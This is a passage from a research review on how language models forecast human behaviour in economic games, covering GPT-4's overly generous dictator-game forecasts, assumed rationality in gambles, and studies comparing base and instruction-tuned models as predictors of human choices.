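The six all-or-nothing games differed only in the verb that described the choice. Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 for each forecast eight times and averaged the answers.

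| Verb in the instructions | People who chose the altruistic option | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 36.9% |
| Give | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Donate | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| Demand | 14.5% | 37.5% |
| Take | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Steal | 29.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would be most altruistic when the selfish option was called stealing, but it did not predict that "boost" would produce the least altruism. All six forecasts were too high, by 22 to 32 points. Subtracting 25 points from each would bring them within 7 points of the real figures, and within 3 points for every verb except "boost".

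That pattern looks like fairly good information about people with a constant added. If it held elsewhere, a user could correct the forecasts without retraining the model. But six games are very few, and Capraro published these results in 2019, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*, turned the collection into a benchmark of 106 experiments and added GPT-4o. They found that GPT-4o shared GPT-4's optimistic bias, underestimating self-interest and overestimating altruism. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did not reproduce the three peaks, and in the earlier draft they often misunderstood the prompt or repeated the same mistake.

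All four chatbots are now old. No results on this benchmark seem to have appeared for any 2026 model or any base model. Newer models may well behave differently, because most of them reason at length before answering, and reasoning made several models less generous when they played these games themselves. It could also make them predict less generosity from other people.

### People as rational gamblers

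These models overestimate how rational people are as well as how generous they are, which makes preference training a less obvious explanation for their errors. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The 9,831 problems came from a dataset of such choices, and at least 15 people had answered each one.

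The standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability. A rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value correlated at 0.48 with people's choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with what people chose.

Part of the difference between 0.94 and 0.48 comes from the format. With step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, so Liu and colleagues ran each problem once. Each forecast was therefore entirely for one gamble, like the expected-value rule, while the human data were shares of participants. A forecaster that always named the majority's choice might also look more rational than the people it was predicting. But the format can't explain the whole difference, because the correlation with expected value was only slightly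 lower when the models had to predict the shares.

If GPT-4 had assumed that dictators also maximise their money, its forecasts would have been too selfish. A normative bias could still explain both errors if it includes a pull towards textbook answers. The textbook answer for gambles is to maximise expected value, while people approve of generosity when money is shared. But this explanation could fit almost any error unless it specifies in advance which norm will shape the forecasts in a given game.

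The models' own choices also differ from people's in different directions, depending on the game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists earlier comparisons in which GPT-3.5 was fairer than people in the dictator game, while GPT-4 was "hyper-rational" in a set of cooperation and bargaining games.

### Guessing what others will guess

The beauty contest game also tests how rational a model expects people to be. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to a fraction p of the average. If p is ½ and a player expects the others to average 50, she should pick about 25. If she expects them to reason the same way, she should pick about 12, and so on down to zero. A player who picks a low number therefore expects the others to think several steps ahead.

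In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of this game, 50 times each, and compared the answers with those from published experiments with people. Nearly all the models' guesses were lower than people's. The researchers concluded that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

That doesn't mean the models overestimated people. To win, a player has to estimate what the others will really do, and the human players were poor at this too. If a player in a group of 18 picks x because she thinks x will be exactly p times the group's average, she must expect the other 17 players to average

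x · (18/p − 1) / 17

The table applies this formula to the two original experiments, whose players were students. The real averages were 27.1 for p = ½ and 36.7 for p = ⅔.

| | Guess, p = ½ | Implied average of the others | Guess, p = ⅔ | Implied average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.1 | 56 | 36.7 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 42 | 22.0 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 40 | 22.2 | 34 |
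| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 26 | 16.2 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 19 | 14.9 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |

At p = ½, Claude Sonnet 4's guess implies an almost perfect forecast. The two GPT models underestimated how much the students would reason, while Gemini and Llama overestimated it. At p = ⅔, the GPT models were nearly right and the other three overestimated the students' reasoning. Llama's guesses would have been reasonable only against almost perfectly rational players.

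These implied forecasts rest on the assumption that each model chose its best response, which the prompt makes doubtful. The prompt described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the model was playing a student as well as predicting students. GPT-4o mini's explanation of one guess shows how a model can do both at once. It started from an average of 50, took two-thirds to get 33, and then chose 22 because others might reason the same way.

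The models did adjust to their opponents. At p = ½, Claude Sonnet 4 picked 5 on average against people who scored high on a test of cognitive reflection and 21 against people who scored low, so it had some information about how people differ in sophistication. Alekseenko and colleagues also caution that their finding does not hold for language models in general, since earlier work on another game found models less sophisticated than people.

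### Social preferences across countries

Forecasts about sharing money also cover only a small part of what a model can predict about people's motives. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* used a survey that measured six preferences, including altruism, trust and willingness to return favours. Eight models answered it in the role of about 70,000 of the real respondents, from 74 countries, based on each person's demographic details, location and language. The answers were role-played choices, although the paper used them as predictions.

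The models' answers agreed modestly with those of the individuals they represented. They reproduced many differences by sex, age and cognitive ability, but were much worse at reproducing differences between countries. These comparisons show whether a model can tell more altruistic people from less altruistic ones, but not whether it gets the average level of generosity right.

All eight models also exaggerated how much more altruistic women are than men, which looks more like a stereotype than a general tendency to make people seem nicer. Forecasts also go wrong on questions that have little to do with generosity or rationality. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports systematic errors in four models' estimates of the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries.

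### From a skewed forecast to a changed world model

The GPT forecasts have a prosocial skew, meaning that they make people look more generous than they are. The simulation answer says that post-training causes this by changing the model's information about people, its world model. To get from the skew to that conclusion, an argument needs at least three premises:

1. The base model's forecasts do not have the skew, or have much less of it.
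2. The skew survives changes in how the researcher elicits the forecast.
3. The skew also affects the model's other inferences about people.

Without a comparison with the base model, the skew could come from pretraining. If the skew disappears when the researcher rephrases the question, the model still has better information that one kind of prompt fails to bring out. If it appears only when someone asks for a distribution of gifts, it may be a habit tied to that kind of question rather than a belief about people that the model uses elsewhere.

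No published run of the dictator-game benchmark tests the base-model premise. GPT-4's base version was never generally available, but researchers could use open models that have both base and tuned versions. A base model may not answer a direct question, but it might do better if asked to complete a table of results from a research article. A noisy forecast from a badly prompted base model would provide little evidence about where the skew came from.

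There is little evidence on elicitation, and some of it counts against the argument. Capraro and colleagues used many different games but always asked the same question about 1,000 people. When GPT-4's categories fitted an experiment badly, they asked it to restate its forecast in 10% steps, but the numbers did not add up to 1,000 even after several attempts. Work on other games suggests that the form of the answer matters, since tuned models predict people better when they write out a whole distribution.

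How much the models overestimate people's rationality depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's forecasts correlated at 0.94 with expected value when it reasoned step by step, but at only 0.28 when it didn't. GPT-4 Turbo often seemed not to use the probabilities at all when it answered directly. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. These forecasts were less rational and, perhaps only by accident, closer to people's actual choices than its forecasts of people were. However, adding demographic profiles to the prompt did not remove the bias, and neither did asking the models to choose as participants instead of predicting.

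There is some evidence that tuned models also assume rationality when they make other inferences about people, but little evidence that they assume generosity. Liu and colleagues gave their models 47 choices made by another person, each between groups of objects, and had them rank the choices by how strongly they showed that the person liked a particular object, X. Choosing X over A and B together, for example, shows a stronger liking than choosing X over A alone. When the objects were sweets, GPT-4o's ranking, with reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes people choose rationally. So the assumption behind GPT-4o's forecasts of gambles also appeared when it inferred preferences from choices.

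This result is not evidence of an effect of preference training, however, because GPT-4o's ranking agreed even more closely with human participants' rankings (0.97). People also interpret others' choices as if they were rational. When the objects were electric shocks and people departed further from the rational model, GPT-4o still agreed more with people (0.87) than with the rational model (at most 0.74).

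The closest test of generosity uses the trust game. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), models saw examples of earlier games and then predicted the share a player would return. The paper infers each model's prior, its expectation before seeing any evidence, from repeated predictions of this kind. This prior predicted the model's behaviour in separate one-shot trials better than a prior based on real trust games did.

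That suggests that a model's expectations about other people affect more than one answer. But the separate trials used almost the same set-up, so they don't show that the expectations carry over to a different kind of question. A more demanding test would be to describe someone who gave half her money to a stranger, then ask the model how unusual she is or how likely she is to help a neighbour. A model that overestimates how generous people are should rate her gift as more ordinary than it is.

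Even if all three premises held, the expression answer could still be right, because every question would have gone through the assistant.

### Other explanations for the skew

Pretraining text may contain more of what people say about morality than of what they do. People write publicly about their donations but seldom about keeping ten dollars from an anonymous stranger. A base model that learned its expectations from such text would overestimate people's generosity even before any preference training. Capraro and colleagues mention the training data as a possible cause alongside RLHF.

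This explanation fits the excess of full givers poorly. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how appropriate each possible gift in the dictator game was, and the ratings peaked at an equal split. A model that confused approval with behaviour should predict too many equal splits, but GPT-4 predicted too few in the 41 games with full data. The same objection applies to the idea that preference training taught the model to predict what people endorse.

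The conversion into 10% steps weakens that objection. In an experiment in Finland, where dictators had €16, GPT-4 predicted that 250 people in 1,000 would give a "moderate amount" of €5 to €9, which it described as about half. The conversion counted only 62.5 of them as giving 50%. Capraro and colleagues found similar results when they left out such cases, but they spread categories over several steps in easier cases too. The conversion is less likely to explain the excess of people predicted to give everything, because "everything" was a separate category in both printed replies.

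Published experiments may also explain the overestimates of generosity, since a model's training data probably contains much more about them than about ordinary sharing. But a model that remembered their results accurately would make accurate forecasts on this benchmark. It could still overestimate generosity if it had forgotten the numbers and remembered only the conclusion that articles draw from the dictator game, that people are less selfish than economic theory assumes. An experiment's number of citations had no significant effect on the error, so there is no sign that GPT-4 predicted famous experiments better than obscure ones.

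Models may also be bad at estimating how people divide among many options. If a model spread people evenly over the eleven possible gifts, with 9.1% at each, the average gift would be 50%, well above the real one. A mixture of about 61% even spread and 39% true distribution would produce GPT-4's average of 42.4%. It would have about 19% of people giving nothing and 16% giving half, both close to GPT-4's figures, but only 9% giving everything, far below the 21.6% that GPT-4 predicted.

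However, GPT-4 usually worked with a handful of categories, and an even spread over five categories puts 20% in the "everything" category. Spreading could explain much of the result, although neither of the printed replies is close to even. In the all-or-nothing games, where an even spread means 50%, five of the six forecasts were between the true figure and 50%. The exception was "steal", at 55%, which spreading can't explain by itself. Spreading is also a poor explanation for the forecasts in some games where dictators can take money. If a dictator can take as much as she can give, an even spread gives an average of zero, but GPT-4 predicted 17.6% across the games of this type.

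Researchers can distinguish spreading from optimism without access to the network. The dictator game confounds them because most people give less than half, so an even spread is also a generous forecast. In an experiment where 80% of people act generously, spreading would push the forecast below 80%, while optimism would push it above. Some existing results suggest spreading. In a Dutch experiment where people gave 43%, GPT-4 predicted 40%, and in an American one where they gave 38%, it predicted 28%. But any noisy forecaster's errors tend to look smaller or change direction in unusually generous samples, so a few selected cases are weak evidence.

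Human forecasters may make the same mistakes. If people expect too much generosity from strangers, a model trained on their writing could have learned to expect it too, and its forecasts would reflect people's beliefs accurately while getting behaviour wrong. Capraro and colleagues compared GPT-4 with experimental results, not with people's forecasts, so their study cannot show whether GPT-4 is more optimistic than an ordinary person. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. They cite earlier work in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves, so a human forecaster would probably also err towards rationality when predicting choices between gambles. How well people would predict the 94 dictator games is still unknown, though it would be inexpensive to test.

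Finally, the skew may come only from the assistant persona's politeness, as the expression answer implies. Capraro and colleagues similarly suggest that RLHF may have made GPT-4 over-optimistic in order to be "politically correct". In the Finnish forecast, GPT-4 said people would give nothing because of personal beliefs, financial circumstances or a lack of trust, and did not mention greed. The same politeness may have influenced the numbers it forecast.

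The two printed replies don't support that suspicion. The tactful Finnish forecast implies average giving of about 31%, close to the human average, while the American forecast, which openly mentions people with a "profit-maximizing mindset", implies 37.5%. Two replies are weak evidence, but they show that a more tactful forecast can predict less giving. A good test of the politeness explanation would keep the experiment the same, ask for the forecast as a sceptical economist or as a table in a research article, and check whether the numbers change. If the skew shrank, the assistant's manner would be at least partly responsible. If it stayed, it could come from pretraining or from a change made by post-training, and only a comparison with the base model could distinguish the two.

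## Base and tuned models compared as predictors of human choices

Three large studies have compared base models with their tuned versions at predicting human choices. Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues found that base models predict better. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that most of the larger tuned models predict better than their base versions. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers extracted predictions from the tuned models. None of the studies reports a separate result for the dictator game or measures whether models overestimate people's generosity.

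### Ten thousand decisions in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues assembled 120 pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a tuned version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- Bargaining (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that may lose value with each round. The person accepts or rejects the other player's offers.
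- Persuasion (3,180 decisions): over 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product, and the person decides whether to buy it.
- Negotiation (1,182 decisions): a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals. The person can accept, reject or trade with somebody else.
- Repeated matrix games (3,900 decisions): people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different option.

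The people were all playing against language models or against moves prepared with GPT-4, though nobody told them so beforehand.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the person's role, the record of the game so far and the beginning of an answer in a fixed format. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answer words and rescaled them so that they summed to 1. For example, if a model gave "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, these became 0.6 and 0.4. This method, called token-probability elicitation, works for both base and tuned models, and the model doesn't have to write anything.

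Each model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and what people did, with each acceptance counted as 1 and each refusal as 0. The model with the higher score won its pair. The researchers left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the valid answers, or if both models scored below 0.3.

| Game | Base model ahead | Tuned model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
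| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

These exclusions removed more than half of the 480 possible comparisons and made the result more lopsided. Without the exclusions, base models won 380 comparisons and lost 100. The pairs are also not fully independent, since 32 of them come from the Qwen family and some models appear in more than one pair. But base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families, so the result doesn't depend on one developer's methods.

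The base models were not very accurate. None reached a correlation of 0.5 outside the matrix games, although even an ideal forecaster could not get close to 1, because single decisions are partly random. Some tuned models had negative correlations. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 and the tuned version −0.27, so the tuned version tended to give acceptance a higher probability where people refused. The median gap between base and tuned versions in bargaining grew with model size, from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

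### Changing the prompt

In the main comparison, Shapira and colleagues gave base models plain text and gave tuned models the chat format they were trained on. The difference in format does not explain the result. When both models in a pair received the same plain text, base models won 5.0 times as often as tuned ones. When both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on, base models won 5.3 times as often.

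The researchers also varied the instructions in the bargaining and negotiation games:

| Instruction | Base model ahead | Tuned model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 101 | 5 |
| Predict what a human participant decided | 105 | 3 |
| Act as an outside observer | 92 | 5 |
| Value fairness | 98 | 4 |
| Maximise personal gain | 100 | 6 |
| Follow a gut feeling | 102 | 4 |

The standard prompt has the model choose as if it were the participant, the "predict" prompt has it predict someone else's choice, and the "personal gain" prompt gives it a selfish persona. If training had changed only the assistant's own choices, the last two prompts should have made the tuned models predict human choices as well as the base models do. They made almost no difference, which is evidence that training changed more than the assistant's own choices.

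Each row of the table compares base and tuned models under the same instruction, so the table doesn't show whether the selfish persona made the tuned models more or less accurate than they were without it. The persona was also the same for every participant, and many participants were presumably not selfish. This condition therefore can't show how well a tuned model predicts selfish people.

The "predict" prompt has a different weakness, because the model must give its forecast in one word. A forecaster who thinks 60% of people would accept an offer should answer "accept" every time. A tuned model that did this would put nearly all its probability on "accept", and the researchers would record a forecast of almost 100%.

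Base models needed a carefully prepared prompt. When the prompt ended with "Answer:" instead of the fixed format, the probability they assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. A charity that typed its question into a base model without such a prompt would probably get no usable forecast.

### Where tuned models predicted better

Tuned models predicted human choices better than base models when there was no history of play. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of base and tuned models on 2,416 one-shot games, in which two players each choose once between two options. The tuned model predicted better in 57 pairs and the base model in 14. Tuned models were also better in all 12 types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, they predicted better by 62 comparisons to 28.

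The same reversal appeared in the first rounds of the repeated games. Tuned models led 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, although only the bargaining lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. From the second round on, base models led 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to a normative bias. Tuned models predict well when people do roughly what a textbook recommends, and badly when people retaliate, return favours or react to a reputation. As direct evidence, they compared predictions for the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. The correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for people's choices, and averaged 0.41 for tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'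 predictions.

The one-shot results need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper's appendix reports correlations between each model's predictions and human choices in these games, and they are close to zero for both base and tuned models. No pair would have met the 0.3 threshold that the researchers used in the repeated games. Such low correlations are also hard to reconcile with the results that tuned models follow the equilibrium fairly well and people follow it even better.

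The lottery results in the same appendix also suggest a simpler explanation than normative bias, which is that much of the tuned models' advantage on lotteries may come from being better at answering a question posed without examples. Tuning helped most where the base model predicted poorly, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.67 in Mistral Nemo and from 0.19 to 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B. Where the base model already predicted well, tuning often made it slightly worse, as in Qwen2 72B, which fell from 0.81 to 0.72. The base model predicted better in 12 of the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, and equally well in two.

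That could also explain the first rounds. At the start of a game, the prompt contains only the instructions. By the fifth round, it also contains four decisions by the same person, and pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns. On this account, base models win in later rounds because they make better use of the examples, whether or not the person is following a norm. Both explanations could be true, and the win counts can't distinguish between them.

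### Textbook answers are not always kind

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. A model whose predictions move towards this equilibrium therefore predicts more selfish choices. If preference training simply made models predict nicer behaviour, it should have moved those predictions towards cooperation.

Shapira and colleagues introduce normative bias as a pull towards behaviour that human judges approve of, which they describe as cooperative and fair, but they measure it as closeness to an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is neither cooperative nor fair. A tuned model might have learned both norms and apply whichever one a question prompts, such as game theory for a payoff table and generosity for a stranger with no money. That would fit GPT-4's overly generous forecasts for the dictator game, but the study didn't test it.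 The correlation of 0.41 pools all 12 types of game, so it doesn't show that tuned models predicted more defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

The 213 wins also don't show which way the tuned models erred, because a correlation ignores any constant error. Suppose people cooperate 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three situations. A model that predicts 60%, 80% and 100% is 40 points too high every time, but its correlation with the true figures is 1. A model that predicts 25%, 45% and 45% is never off by more than 15 points, but its correlation is 0.87, so it would lose to the first model. A base model could therefore beat its tuned version and still have the larger prosocial skew.

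### Twenty-six million responses

Binz and colleagues covered far more kinds of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on topics such as memory, language, gambling, moral judgement and economic games. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones.

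The score is the average of −log(probability) over the real responses in each transcript, so lower is better. A response that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The best model was the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, with an average of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%. Unlike a correlation, this score penalises a constant error, but neither measure shows the direction of the error.

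In almost every comparison, the base model predicted human choices better than the versions trained from it. The researchers express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect.

| Type of post-training | Average gap in favour of the base model (d) |
|---|---|
| Vision | 0.07 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
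| Reasoning | 0.14 |

The gaps are consistent but small. They can't be attributed to preference training in particular, because the models labelled "instruction-tuned" had usually been through several stages of training.

The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the tuned models were losing more of the predictive ability they had gained in pretraining. This is a reason not to assume that newer assistants are free of the problem, but the trend comes from one company's models, and the generations differ in many ways besides the amount of post-training.

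The gap was much smaller for economic games than for most other tasks. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports an average gap of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks. Economic games should have been among the worst affected if preference training mainly distorted how generous a model expects people to be. Binz and colleagues suggest instead that post-training pulls models away from ordinary human language and replaces human reasoning errors with correct answers.

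The average of 0.06 may also combine opposite effects. Shapira and colleagues found that base models did better in repeated matrix games, while tuned models seemed to do better in one-shot games. They took both sets of games from experiments that are also among the economic games in Psych-201, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

Overconfidence alone can't explain the gap, because post-training also changed which answers the models rated most probable. Overconfidence would lower a score based on log-probability, which drops sharply when a model gives 1% to something a person did. But if training had only sharpened the probabilities, a model's most probable answer would have stayed the same, and so would the share of responses for which that answer was right. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that this share fell too. The reward tilt can cause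 such a change by moving an answer from second place to first.

The chat format doesn't explain the gap between base and tuned models either. The main results come from plain transcripts, and the tuned models did even worse when the researchers added the chat format, especially in Qwen3.

Binz and colleagues tested whether telling a model about the participant it is simulating improves its predictions. Before each transcript, they put a short interview giving whatever they knew of the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. The effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and tuned models. It was also negligible in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

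The profiles may still be useful. After the first few trials, a transcript already contains the participant's own answers, which probably predict the next answer better than the person's age does. Profiles might help more with a single decision, such as a one-shot dictator game. Still, the result makes it seem less likely that a more detailed persona prompt will undo the effects of post-training.

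### Forecasts written as percentages

Hu and colleagues asked models to predict how the answers of a whole group divide among the options. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys from several continents, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes. The score compares a model's prediction Q with the real distribution P and with an even spread U over the options:

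S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

Total variation distance (TVD) is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 70–30, an even spread has a TVD of 0.2. A forecast of 60–40 has a TVD of 0.1 and scores 50, while a forecast of 100–0 has a TVD of 0.3 and scores −50. In practice, the researchers divide by the even spread's average TVD across the whole dataset, so that the score is still defined when people split evenly.

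Of 45 models, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Ten models predicted human choices less accurately than an even spread across the options would have. Letting a model reason first made little difference, and Claude's score fell slightly to 39.5.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
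| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that tuned models do better above 10 billion parameters, although OLMo 2 13B is an exception.

The benchmark also includes OLMo models from several training stages, which makes it possible, as it rarely is, to separate the effect of preference training from that of earlier stages. At 32 billion parameters, the score fell from 15.9 to 11.3 after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 19.8 after preference training with DPO. At 13 billion, it fell from 13.8 to −20.5 and recovered to 9.4. Only the 7-billion model got worse with DPO, going from −11.4 to −19.6. In the two larger models, preference training improved forecasts that supervised fine-tuning had damaged. Part of this recovery may have come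 from the models getting better at writing sensible percentages, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training generally ruins a model's predictions of people.

The effect of tuning also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with a strong consensus. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. On the most divisive questions, tuning lowered the score.

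With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76–24. The dictator game is close to this value. In Capraro and colleagues' 41 experiments with full data, the normalised entropy would be 0.81 if the gifts other than nothing, half and everything were spread evenly, and lower if they were spread less evenly. So the SimBench pattern gives no strong reason to expect either kind of model to predict dictator games better.

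Some of the base models' advantage on divisive questions requires no knowledge of people. A model that always predicted an even spread of answers would score nearly 100 on a question that divides people evenly, and far below zero on one where people agree. Most base models scored low overall, so their predictions may often have been close to an even spread simply because they were uncertain.

Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to split the average effect of tuning into two parts. One regression estimated how much tuning narrows a model's predictions, and a second estimated how the score depends on tuning and narrowness. Tuning lowered the entropy of predictions by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy corresponded to a score 15.6 points higher, so narrowing lowered the score by about 1.7 points. With narrowness held constant, tuned models scored 6.5 points higher than base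 models. The net gain from tuning was 4.7 points.

The researchers attribute the 6.5 points to better instruction following. But they extracted predictions from base and tuned models in different ways, so the analysis can't separate the benefit of tuning from that of the extraction method used for tuned models.

The benchmark also included persona prompts that named one characteristic of a group. The researchers picked questions on which such groups differ, and all five leading models tested did worse on these groups than on the general population. Scores fell by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. These descriptions, like the profiles in Psych-201, did little to help a tuned model.

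One of the 20 datasets bears directly on selfishness. It contains answers to a test of Machiavellianism, the belief that manipulating others is justified if it works. Even the best models predicted these answers very badly, often worse than if they had given every answer equal probability. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training stops models from simulating such attitudes. However, all five models in that comparison were tuned, so the failure could have come from pretraining instead. The test-takers had also sought out the test on a personality-test website, so they may differ from the general population in ways the models had no information about. The models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has little to do with selfishness.

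### Two ways to extract a prediction

For base models, Hu and colleagues used token probabilities, as the other two studies did. They asked tuned models for a verbalized distribution, which is a written prediction of what percentage of the group would choose each option, such as "30% choose A, 70% choose B".

They chose this method because it worked much better. When they also used token probabilities for tuned models, every model they tried scored far lower than with written percentages, and many scored far below zero. If they had used token probabilities throughout, base models would probably have won on this benchmark too.

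| | Shapira and colleagues | Binz and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | One person's next decision in a game | Each response of one participant | How a group's answers divide |
| Base models | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Tuned models | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Written percentages |
| Score | Correlation | Log-probability | Distance between distributions |
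| Better predictor | Base, except without a history of play | Base, by a small margin | Tuned, in most larger models |

Token probabilities and written percentages measure different things in a tuned model. Token probabilities show how likely the model is to give each answer itself, as the assistant or in a role. After preference training, a model may say "accept" 99% of the time in a situation where 60% of people accept. Written percentages are the model's forecast of what other people will choose, and they can describe a divided population even if the model writes the same numbers every time.

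The results conflict less than they seem to, because Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues mostly tested tuned models as stand-ins for a participant, which is close to a role-played choice, while Hu and colleagues tested them as forecasters. Post-training could make a model worse as a stand-in and better as a forecaster. The same tuned models also predicted groups far better when they wrote percentages than when predictions were read from their next-word probabilities, so post-training could leave information about people in the network that those probabilities no longer reflect.

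The method can't be the whole explanation, though, because Shapira and colleagues also used token probabilities for lotteries, and tuned models still predicted choices better than base models. Lotteries resemble the questions in SimBench because in both cases the model gets a single question with no history, and researchers compare its answer with the choices of a whole group. Both the type of task and the method therefore seem to matter. No published study seems to have asked a tuned model to write percentages for the decisions in repeated games, which would be the most informative comparison to add.

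Written percentages aren't a cure for bias either. GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game were in this form, and they were too generous.

### Base models as mixtures of people

In September 2026, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offered a theory of why base models make better stand-ins. They describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers:

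P(next words | text) = the sum over all speakers of P(speaker | text) × P(next words | text, speaker)

Suppose a text could come from a selfish speaker, who shares money 10% of the time, or a generous one, who shares it 80% of the time. If both are equally likely, the model should predict a 45% chance of sharing. If the text then shows the speaker refusing to help a friend, the probability that the speaker is selfish might rise to 90%, which lowers the predicted chance of sharing to 17%. A good base model makes this adjustment without being told to be selfish. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training fixes the speaker's personality in advance, so the text has much less influence on it.

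This would explain why tuned models fall further behind base models as a game goes on. Each round reveals more about the player, and a base model can use that to narrow down who is playing. It may also explain why adding a few demographic details helps so little, since many different people fit the description of a 41-year-old bus driver from Ohio.

Kang and colleagues tested the theory on conversations rather than games. They had seven pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, write a human speaker's next message in five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads and chatbot logs. They then measured how closely the set of generated messages matched the set of human ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and two sets of chatbot logs, while their tuned versions scored much lower. The base models' messages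 were also more varied.

In one of the tasks, a traveller with a list of private wishes talks to an assistant who is planning a trip. The assistant began one conversation by asking how the traveller was. The human participant and the base model just said they were fine, but the tuned model also asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. An AI annotator found an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message from tuned models, 0.9 to 1.2 from base models and 0.9 from humans. The tuned traveller was far easier for an assistant to deal with than the human one, though no more generous. Such an error is easy to miss in an economic game, where a player can do little more than choose an amount.

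Base models used as stand-ins for people sometimes wander off the subject, and in a long conversation they can lose track of what the speaker wanted. To address this, Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and a tuned model picks the one that fits best but may not edit it. In their tests, the tandem's messages matched human ones about as closely as the base models' did, with nearly as much variety. In conversations about bookings, it also reproduced the order in which people ask, answer and confirm better than any of the larger single models they tested.

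No one has tried the tandem design on economic games, where the selection step could bring back the assistant's preferences. Suppose a base model shares the money in 40% of its continuations. If it writes eight candidates, there is a 98% chance that at least one shares. A tuned model that always picked a sharing candidate would therefore make the tandem share 98% of the time, even though the base model wrote every word. To avoid this, the tuned model would have to reject only off-topic or incoherent candidates and ignore how much each one shares.

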